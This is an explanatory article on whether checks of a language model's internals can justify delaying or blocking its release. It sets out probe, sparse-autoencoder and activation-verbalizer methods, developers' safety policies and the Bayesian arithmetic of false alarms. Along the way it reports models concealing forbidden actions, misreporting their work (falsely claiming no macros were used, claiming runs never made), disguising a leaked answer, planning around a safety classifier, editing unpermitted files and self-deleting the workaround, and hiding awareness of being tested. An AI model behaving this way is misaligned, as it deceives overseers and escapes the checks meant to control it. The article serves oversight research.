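# What evidence a check on a model's internals needs before it can block a release

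## What a check on a model's internals is and how it could stop a release

An internal-feature check looks for signs of a safety problem, such as deception or an attempt to cheat on a task, in the numbers a language model computes rather than in the text it writes. Developers normally decide whether to release a model based on what it writes and does in tests. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also published readings from inside several of its models as part of their pre-release safety assessments.

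The result of such a check could in principle delay or stop a release. Whether it should depends on how often the check is wrong and how much the developer relies on it. A false alarm can keep a sound model off the market, and a missed flaw can let a dangerous model pass the check and be released.

### Tools for reading activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes it to the next layer. These lists, called activations, hold much of what the model has extracted from the text so far and much of what shapes its next word, but nobody can read them by eye. Examining one number at a time doesn't help much either, because single artificial neurons turned out to respond to several different kinds of thing, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025)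 recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The information is in patterns across many numbers. Researchers can start from a concept and search for patterns that go with it, or they can break the activations into parts first and then work out what each part does.

To build a linear probe, researchers first choose a concept to detect. When Anthropic assessed a model called Claude Mythos Preview, it wanted to detect evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is in a test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, researchers generated prompts that described the same situation with and without wording such as "this is a test", averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, *w*. The probe scores any new activation *h* by the product *w · h* (the two lists multiplied number by number and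 added up), and a high score means that *h* lies further towards the "test" side. In one conversation that scored in the top 5%, the model played a shopping assistant on a darknet market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and in its reasoning it discussed nuclear proliferation but never mentioned a test. Anthropic found this probe somewhat noisy.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions *d₁, d₂, d₃ …* and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of them, *h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …*. It is trained to keep nearly all the weights at zero. Each direction is a feature, and researchers label it by reading the passages where its weight is largest. During one of Mythos Preview's training tasks, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model was searching the file system for information about how the task was scored.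 The model eventually found the grading criteria.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), produces sentences instead of scores. Researchers make three copies of a model. One stays frozen and supplies activations. The second, the activation verbalizer, takes a single activation, *h*, and writes a short text. The third, the activation reconstructor, uses only that text to compute an estimate, *ĥ*, of the original activation. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to reduce the squared distance ‖*h − ĥ*‖². The reasoning is that if the activation can be rebuilt from the text, the text must carry much of the activation's information.

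Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information the text carries. The NLAs they evaluated in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The training objective doesn't reward truth, though, or even legible English. The researchers got legible text by first training both halves on ordinary summaries of passages and then penalising drift. The text can still contain made-up claims, so a fluent sentence from an NLA is a lead to follow up. For example, in a training task that forbade macros, Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had used none. The NLA's text described that line as a way to mislead the grader, a motive that appeared nowhere in the model's own output.

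Behavioural evaluations judge a model only by what it writes or does. In one Anthropic evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about him, and testers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. In a run that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion that the scenario was a test. The NLA's text for the same run included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that text is accurate, the good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looked, because a model that recognises a test may act differently outside one. The main attraction of internal checks is that they might reveal beliefs a model doesn't express, but these findings are also the hardest to verify because there is no independent record of the model's beliefs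 to compare them with.

### Alarms, clean readings and their errors

In an invented case, a developer runs one check on 200 model versions, and someone later works out which versions actually had the flaw.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Clean reading | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The 19 alarms on sound versions are false positives, and the 2 flawed versions that passed are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of flawed versions that the check flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound versions that it flags, 19 of 190, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all versions that are flawed, 10 of 200, or 5%. Despite the check's fairly good sensitivity and false-positive rate, only 8 of its 27 alarms (about 30%) are correct, because sound versions far outnumber flawed ones. With a base rate of 50%, 89% of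 the same check's alarms would be correct.

An alarm supports the claim that a flaw is present. One good instance is enough for that claim, and people can often examine the instance by other means. In the macro case, anyone can read the script and confirm that it contains both the macro and the false declaration, so only the claim about motive depends on the NLA's reading.

A clean reading supports the claim that the flaw is absent from every place it could have been. A probe finds only the concept its designers chose. SAE dictionaries have gaps that researchers cannot predict. An NLA reads one layer and must write hundreds of tokens for each activation, so nobody runs it on every token. To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. The flaw may also not arise in the test conversations. If a perfect detector finds nothing in 1,000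 of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on the flaw's rate is still about 3 in 1,000, or about 3,000 cases in every million conversations after release.

Detectors are also far from perfect. Anthropic tested NLAs in an auditing game, in which an automated investigator has to find a hidden motivation that researchers trained into a small model. With an NLA and no access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, against less than 3% with other tools. That improvement is useful for raising alarms, but it gives very little reason to trust a clean reading. The investigator had to name the motivation, while a check would only need to notice that something is off, so 15% is only a rough stand-in for sensitivity. But if it replaces the 80% in the table, a clean reading lowers the chance that a version is flawed only from 5% to 4.7%.

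The same weak check could still raise useful alarms. If its sensitivity stayed at 15% but its false-positive rate fell to 0.5%, about 61% of its alarms would be correct, given a base rate of 5%. The value of an alarm depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which developers can at least estimate from ordinary material, since that is plentiful. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their evaluation-awareness measure on 50 transcripts of real coding work, it flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. How much a clean reading is worth depends on sensitivity, which developers can measure only with models known to have the flaw. Those are scarce, and the ones researchers build on purpose may not resemble the ones that arise by accident.

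### From a finished training run to a release

Training produces a series of saved versions, or snapshots, and assessment begins before the last one is saved. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, starting on February 24, 2026. Various snapshots then went through capability tests, behavioural audits and trials by outside testers, including government bodies. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the new model changes the company's published risk assessment.

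According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of outside trustees) must approve the risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what already exists. Since a policy change that Anthropic announced in April 2026, the Trust can also request outside review of these reports. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work, because the model's behaviour showed that it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The policy did not require this restriction.

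At OpenAI, by contrast, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, and company leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says these recommendations range from approving deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections. A board committee oversees major releases, and OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) says the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. These arrangements may change. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version of its framework and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind after an unreleased model reached external systems during testing.

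A finding can also change the terms of a release without stopping it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability and so needed stronger safeguards. A check on a model's internals could be used at any of these points, including before staff get access, and what it would have to prove depends on the action that follows.

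### Four roles for a check

A check on a model's internals needs the least evidence when its role is to prompt an investigation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA text from one of those conversations kept mentioning Russian well before the model wrote any, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They found the faulty data, which paired prompts that someone had translated into English with replies still in the original language. If the NLA had been wrong, they would have wasted a few days. Anthropic could tolerate even cruder signals when it used SAE features to monitor Mythos Preview's training. It flagged any transcript on which a feature reached the 99th percentile of a reference set, a threshold that about one in a hundred ordinary transcripts reaches by definition. A Claude-based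 pipeline then sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which, for example, the model had only been reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

A check can also count as one piece of evidence among several, but deciding how far it should move the overall judgement requires a comparison. In Mythos Preview's simulated audits, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, most of them visible only in NLA text. In real coding sessions the figure was about 0.3%, which makes the 7.6% easier to interpret. It also matters whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Anthropic's probe and its NLA agreed only weakly overall, and it placed more trust in the transcripts that both flagged. Anthropic used internal evidence to support other findings in its June 2026 assessment of a later model, Mythos 5. Behavioural tests had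 already turned up occasional reckless actions, and Anthropic added that its internal readings indicated the model was aware of crossing a line. Of the four roles, this is the only one in which a clean reading counts as evidence, and it counts only modestly because it can establish so little.

A hold is a pause in the release until someone has investigated an alarm. Because the reading can now delay a release before anyone has confirmed it, the developer needs to fix a threshold in advance and measure the false-positive rate over a whole assessment. The rate for a single turn can be very misleading. At 0.3% per turn, a check would flag at least one turn in almost any assessment of a few thousand turns, so a rule that paused the release for any flagged turn would pause almost every release. Staff would soon learn to dismiss the alarms. Some error is still tolerable, because the investigation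 can lift the hold.

A veto blocks the release on the check alone, with no later step to catch a mistake. If investigators confirm the flaw by some other route, the developer has ordinary grounds to stop, and the check has only prompted the investigation. A true veto applies when the model behaves well and no other test finds anything, but the check still indicates a flaw. OpenAI's committee can delay a release, but there people weigh the concerns. The evidence for trusting the check must therefore exist before it flags a model. That evidence has to show that the signal tracks the flaw itself rather than, for example, fiction about the flaw, and that it does so in the exact version up for release. Anthropic ran its internal analyses of Mythos Preview on a variety of early versions, and warned that the behaviour they illustrated might not fully represent that of the final version.

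## How AI laboratories use internal evidence in release decisions today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, but under none of those rules can a reading from inside the model delay or block a release. Anthropic comes closest, and has reported internal evidence in its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Several of the readings were worrying, but each time people at the company weighed them with the other evidence and went ahead with some form of release. Anthropic had not published in advance what reading would have changed the decision.

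### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations while it runs. Researchers find a direction associated with the idea "this is a test", subtract it, and repeat the behavioural tests. If the model now behaves worse, some of its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. Anthropic investigated evaluation awareness again for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and applied the same general method to Claude Mythos Preview that spring.

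The Mythos Preview experiment used three directions, each built from pairs of matched prompts. One pair type contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, another contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third was about agents that behave differently when watched. Anthropic subtracted each direction at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 matches the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer. Much higher strengths made the model produce broken or odd text. As a control, the researchers also steered with directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

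Subtracting the test-related directions made the model mention tests less often, so the intervention seems to have worked as intended. The model also behaved moderately worse, mostly by cooperating more with human misuse. Deception rose a little, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, even after steering. Anthropic noted that the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. This comparison is demanding for Mythos Preview because the older models kept any benefit from their own test awareness. But it only ranks Mythos Preview against its predecessors and doesn't establish how much hidden misbehaviour is too much. The experiment also used an early version of the model, and steering at a strength of 0.1 may have removed only part of the awareness.

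The same three directions increased deception and important omissions slightly more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, though Anthropic's system card described the effect as modest overall. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of that document, Anthropic wrote that the finding needed further work and that it had not fully resolved it before release. Anthropic had also given Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the card's alignment section for comment. It broadly agreed with the model's reply, which was that the assessment had been put together under time pressure and that questions about evaluation awareness remained open. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

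This is the clearest published example of a developer releasing a model while an internal finding was unresolved. The decision may well have been right, since a slight increase in a modest effect is a weak reason to stop a release. But nobody outside the company can tell how large the effect would have had to be to stop it. If the limit was "larger than modest", people chose the word "modest" after seeing the result.

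Anthropic treated later models similarly. In May, it reported some concerning hints about evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders in Claude Opus 4.8, and treated them as trends to watch. It kept its overall rating of alignment risk at "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", according to a passage from the card quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, again with modest effects on behaviour.

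### Unspoken suspicion and concealment in Mythos Preview

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic also began to count how often a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. According to the card's summary, this happened in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. The 7.6% figure reported earlier comes from the same work, but it is a share of turns rather than transcripts.

Anthropic first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. It then ran the NLA (which the card calls an activation verbalizer) on the punctuation mark that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about the reply it is about to give. A second model judged whether the resulting text showed awareness of a test. It found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in the remaining 7.6%. An investigation can split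 into several conversations, and 28.7% of those contained unspoken awareness. More than half of whole investigations contained it, perhaps partly because some end with a debrief that discusses evaluation openly.

So the same readings can be reported as about 8%, about 29% or most. All three are accurate, but under a rule such as "pause if awareness exceeds 20%", the model would pass on the first figure and be paused on either of the others. Anyone using this measurement to hold a release would have to choose the unit before running it.

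Anthropic concluded that 29% was low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it a "reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior". The method was new, so Anthropic had no figure from an earlier model for comparison. Stronger support for the conclusion comes from the scenarios that aroused suspicion especially often, including ones in which the model faced shutdown or discovered wrongdoing during an ordinary task. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in those scenarios and elsewhere. If suspicion were producing most of the good behaviour, the scores would probably differ. This evidence isn't conclusive, because those scenarios also differ from the rest in other ways.

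The readings linked to concealment came from a few real incidents. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. In one case, the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked value without disclosing the leak, and widened the confidence interval so that the answer would not look suspiciously good.

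The SAE features helped distinguish the accident from the cover-up. None of the worrying features was active while the model wrote the search, which suggests it wasn't looking for the answer. Features labelled as cheating and holding privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Features labelled as avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active while the model chose the interval.

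In another incident, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, and designed its workaround to delete itself afterwards. The model wrote in a code comment that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean, which is a plausible reason. The NLA's text described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection". The bad behaviour was already on record, and the internal reading was evidence about which explanation to believe.

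The tools didn't always agree, though. When a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, the model planned a way around the block. SAE features for policy violation and secrecy were active, but the NLA's text described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the two by taking the features as evidence that the model knew it was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. In a training task, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify it. The NLA's text referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but no SAE feature for graders appeared. Anthropic was inclined to believe the NLA and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned such a feature.

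Both interpretations are reasonable, but researchers made them case by case, after seeing the readings. A different team could have read the first case as a false alarm from the SAE or a miss by the NLA. That matters little when the aim is to understand an incident, but it would matter a great deal if one of the tools could stop a release.

Anthropic changed its training at several points with these incidents in mind, and found no clear cover-ups in the final version. It kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of behavioural evidence of the model's cyber skills, such as its success in a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. It didn't cite the internal readings as a reason for that decision.

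### Reading Fable 5.1's flagged transcripts

By September 2026 internal evidence had become a more routine part of the assessment, and Anthropic used it slightly differently. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, presents the internal analysis in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is. Anthropic used the analysis to look for intentions that the model's written reasoning might not reveal.

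Anthropic began with transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. A Claude-based investigator used an NLA to search them for places where the internal text differed from what the model had written or went beyond it. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, rated how informative each was about the model's motives on a five-point scale, and passed them to human reviewers.

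The listed patterns appear worrying. In some transcripts, the model appeared to believe that its environment was fake and that it had been offered a chance to take an unauthorised action, which it then took. In others, it appeared to have settled on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it, or to represent a user as having approved something they hadn't. One published example comes from a coding conversation in which the model could not run code. It wrote that one of its two strategies won decisively "in my runs", but the NLA's text at that point included the words "never actually ran it in the session".

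That example is easy to confirm, because the conversation contained no tool that could have run the simulation. Another example is much harder to check. Over many simulated months, the model talked to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending that they turn to friends and a therapist. The NLA's text repeatedly described the exchange as a graded exercise. Much later, the model's visible reasoning included a brief passage on whether the scenario was a role-play or a consistency test, which gives the earlier readings some support.

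Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern and that they were consistent with what it had seen in earlier models. It released Fable 5.1 to the public. This evidence for release has two weaknesses. First, all the activations came from an early snapshot and the transcripts had already looked bad, so the exercise can't show how often the patterns occur in the released model or find a problem that the behavioural monitoring missed entirely. Second, agreement with earlier models is reassuring only if those models were sound in this respect, because a comparison with the previous release can reveal a sudden change but not a flaw that every model in the series shares.

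### How the readings enter Anthropic's risk argument

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives these findings an indirect role in release decisions. They are mostly evidence about a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Under earlier versions of the policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level", and the company ran evaluations largely to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, keeps a list of thresholds but puts more weight on an overall argument about risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports. When Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than the ones in the last report, it must also publish how the new model's capabilities and propensities change the analysis.

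The argument consists of numbered claims. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic went through them and said which needed updating:

- Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The new model was 1.6 to 2.1 times as successful as Mythos Preview at completing harmful side tasks undetected on a benchmark called LinuxArena. Anthropic judged that the claim was not significantly weaker, partly because it now used a stronger monitor.
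- Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic found nothing in the alignment assessment, which includes the NLA findings, that implied more risk than its previous most capable model posed.
- Claims 3 and 4 each rest on several sub-claims, and one sub-claim under each draws on the alignment assessment. Anthropic considered that evidence somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the new model less, but thought the other sub-claims made up for it.

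An NLA reading is therefore one part of an assessment that is one of several supports for a claim. This arrangement protects a release against a single false alarm. It could also reduce the weight given to a correct alarm, since at each step people can decide that the other evidence outweighs it. The structure includes no standard for how strong a reading would have to be to defeat a claim.

Anthropic has changed its overall rating of catastrophic alignment risk once in 2026, raising it from "very low" to "low" in its August Risk Report. It did so because of behaviour observed in newly disclosed incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not because of evidence from a model's internals. It raised the rating even though it thought its existing arguments probably still supported "very low".

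Anthropic's closest equivalent to a release hold was an earlier step, a 24-hour review that Mythos Preview had to pass before staff could use it widely. With previous models, staff could start as soon as a snapshot seemed ready. This time Anthropic kept the model away from its internal coding agents and limited it to a small group of testers while a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. One was a behavioural audit with the model's evaluation awareness suppressed. The team combined the findings in a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

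Internal evidence was thus part of a real gate, and the pause applied by default, without anyone having to raise an alarm. However, Anthropic published no result that would have kept the pause in place, and the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. In a retrospective, the company wrote that the review had not tested the model enough in the long autonomous sessions it was most worried about, and that a 24-hour limit had encouraged people to look for blatant failures. It plans to repeat the exercise with future models and rehearse it on earlier snapshots.

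### The goal of testing the methods on misaligned models

To give internal evidence more authority, Anthropic would need to know how often its methods find a flaw that is really there. For a time, it had a related public goal. In the May 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of dated safety goals, Anthropic wrote that its alignment assessments would "incorporate findings from our interpretability research". The assessments would also include exercises with intentionally misaligned models, known as model organisms, to check that the company's methods worked. Anthropic set a target date of October 1, 2026, and said it would publish the findings in system cards or Risk Reports.

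On October 19, Anthropic reported on the goal and retired it. The company said interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and featured in all recent system cards. It also said it had used model organisms to challenge its arguments about alignment and had published the results in Risk Reports, "though not as extensively as we had intended". The goal also included a systematic review of training data. Anthropic tried this on a representative sample but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews hadn't caught. The company said it would spend more time considering which alignment goals were most effective.

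Anthropic visibly brought interpretability into its assessments, as it had promised. It had also promised to test whether the methods work on models with known flaws, but by its own account it did less of this than planned. This testing is harder, and it matters more to anyone considering a hold or a veto, because a method can appear in every system card without anyone learning its sensitivity.

Despite the retirement, Anthropic's October roadmap still lists "systematic alignment audits" among the things the company expects to be doing consistently by the time AI can automate large amounts of research, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. But the audits no longer have their own deadline, and the only thing Anthropic still commits to "at a minimum" is publishing up-to-date versions of its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave.

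### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company has been revising, requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Where the danger is that the model itself is misaligned, OpenAI can argue, for example, that the model can't carry out the harm on its own, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, or that oversight would catch it. Signs of deception or scheming would weaken the second argument. Readings of the model's activations could in principle provide such signs, but the framework has no rule for them.

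OpenAI's research has produced one of the better candidates for an internal warning sign. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied models that start behaving badly on unrelated subjects after training on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong health advice. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after this training. The feature that best explained the change, which they called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly in ordinary text to the words of morally dubious characters. Adding this feature's direction to a well-behaved model's activations made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced the misbehaviour.

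In some of the researchers' experiments, the feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the behavioural test still found no misalignment. A developer would want this kind of early warning from an internal check. But the researchers had made the flawed models themselves, so they knew which ones to compare and what had gone wrong. The result remains a research finding, and OpenAI's framework does not make it a condition of release.

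The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. When a model reaches one, the company must prepare a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, called a safety case, and a governance body must find it adequate before external release. As an initial approach to models that might deceive their overseers, the framework proposes having an automated monitor read the model's written reasoning. It leaves open what to do once that reasoning can no longer be monitored, pending further research. A safety case could include evidence from activations, but the framework doesn't require such evidence or specify how much it should count.

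DeepMind's interpretability researchers have become more sceptical of elaborate explanations. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple linear probes did better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, especially on kinds of request absent from the training data, so the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues proposed a wider change of direction, which was to spend less effort on reverse-engineering whole networks and more on specific safety problems, to measure progress on concrete tasks, and to try the simplest method first.

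This approach suits a release decision because comparing two detectors on the same task gives a decision maker usable error rates, which a plausible label on a feature does not. The comparison also suggests that the most detailed account of a model's internals is not necessarily the best basis for a check.

### Checks that already act on live traffic

Two of these companies use internal readings to block conversations rather than releases. In Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks for Fable 5.1, a probe examines the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second model. Anthropic combines the two results to decide whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, a flagged request then goes to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepts that this will stop some harmless work, and chose a wide safety margin because of the model's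 increased cyber skills.

Google DeepMind also runs probes in versions of Gemini available to users. Those probes were informed by research described in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that probes that detected misuse in short inputs lost accuracy on long ones, and describes how the researchers redesigned them to handle long inputs. The researchers also found that pairing a probe with a language model that checks the uncertain cases gave good accuracy with little compute.

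A probe's reading is much easier to trust for monitoring traffic than for deciding on a release. Traffic supplies a huge number of cases, so the developer can measure false alarms and adjust the threshold, whereas a release happens once. A mistake in monitoring usually gives one user a worse answer. The probes also look for a subject or a kind of request, which people can label by reading the conversation, but nobody can label a hidden motive that way.

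Anthropic has started to extend live monitoring to the model's own conduct. In a December 3, 2026 update on his team's priorities, Jack Lindsey of its interpretability group wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. The team would therefore concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that make such translations, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

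## How the costs of the two errors set the standard

Whether a check is reliable enough to stop a release depends on how often it makes mistakes and how much harm they do. A developer could block a release on a faint suspicion if blocking a sound model did almost no harm, or wait until it was nearly certain of a flaw if releasing a flawed model did little harm. In practice, both mistakes can do substantial harm, and most of the figures needed to compare them are guesses.

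### What each error costs

Delay is the easiest cost of a false alarm to estimate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Holding one release would cost much less per day, because the company would keep selling its existing models. If we assume that a new model raises revenue by 10%, a four-week delay costs about $520 million in sales. Delays of roughly this length happen. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 in June while US officials reviewed its security risks, and was ready to launch it in early July.

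The other harms of a false alarm are harder to estimate in money. The developer may retrain the model to remove a flaw it doesn't have, which could take days or require repeating much of the training. Users go without the model's help, which includes repairs to their systems if the model is good at finding software flaws. Staff who have investigated one false alarm will probably take the next alarm less seriously.

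A delay may also help rivals get ahead, and if they are less careful, it could make the world less safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company won't slow its frontier work alone and expects to lose to competitors unless it gets AI to improve itself. Falling behind may do real harm, but the developer that estimates this harm also profits from the release, so outsiders have reason to discount the estimate.

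The harm from a miss varies much more widely. A flawed model might write bad code for a few customers, or attack other people's computers, as OpenAI's models attacked those of the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it, although this disrupts customers and doesn't undo harm already done. Once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it can't withdraw the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason for caution when the company postponed an open-weight model, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025).

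Nobody has a credible figure for the costs at the top of the range. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

### The probability that justifies a block

Let *p* be the probability that the model has a serious flaw, given all the evidence so far. Let *C_FP* be the cost of wrongly blocking a sound model and *C_FN* the cost of wrongly releasing a flawed one, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. If the developer blocks, it makes a mistake only when the model is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_FP*. If it releases, its expected cost is *p* × *C_FN*. Blocking is cheaper when

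*p* × *C_FN* > (1 − *p*) × *C_FP*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C_FP* / (*C_FP* + *C_FN*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 1/6, or about 17%, if a miss costs 5 times as much as a false alarm, and 1/51, or about 2%, if a miss costs 50 times as much. If a false alarm costs $520 million, the assumed cost of the delay, these ratios correspond to misses costing $2.6 billion and $26 billion.

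Doctors often use the same rule in reverse, because patients find it easier to name a risk they would act on than to say how bad a missed cancer would be. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A developer's leaders could likewise state the probability of a hidden flaw at which they would refuse to release a model. If they called the flaw catastrophic but would still release at any probability below 10%, they would be treating the catastrophe as only nine times as bad as wrongly blocking a release.

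### How far an alarm moves the probability

The threshold applies to the probability of a flaw after the check, which depends on the base rate as well as the check's error rates. Suppose 1% of models have the flaw, and the check flags 95% of flawed models and 1% of sound ones. Among 10,000 models, 100 are flawed and the check flags 95 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 sound ones, so 95 of the 194 alarms are correct, or about 49%.

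Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any inputs. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the probability of a flaw after an alarm is

*p* = *bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of a flaw before the check are 1 to 99, and an alarm multiplies them by *s*/*f*, which is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 95, so the odds become 95 to 99. The same check gives very different results at other base rates:

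| Base rate | Chance of a flaw after an alarm | Chance of a flaw after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.0005% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 49% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 91% | 0.6% |

At a base rate of 1%, an alarm justifies a block under either cost ratio. At 0.1%, it does so only if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 0.01% it isn't enough under either ratio. Few checks are likely to be this accurate. The check in the earlier example of 200 model versions has a likelihood ratio of only 8 (80% divided by 10%). At a base rate of 1%, its alarm would mean a 7.5% chance of a flaw.

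Combining Bayes' rule with the cost threshold gives the standard that a check has to meet. An alarm justifies a block when

*s*/*f* > (*C_FP* / *C_FN*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*.

At a base rate of 1% and a cost ratio of 5, a positive result must have a likelihood ratio of at least about 20 to justify a block. A check with 80% sensitivity would then need a false-positive rate of 4% or less. If the base rate is 0.1%, the maximum false-positive rate falls to 0.4%.

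In the bottom row of the table, 10% of models are flawed and the threshold is 2%, so the developer has reason to block before running the check and needs a clean reading to release. A clean reading from a check with 95% sensitivity could justify release. But one from the check with 15% sensitivity described earlier would lower the chance of a flaw only to about 9.5%, which is still above the threshold, so it would not change the decision.

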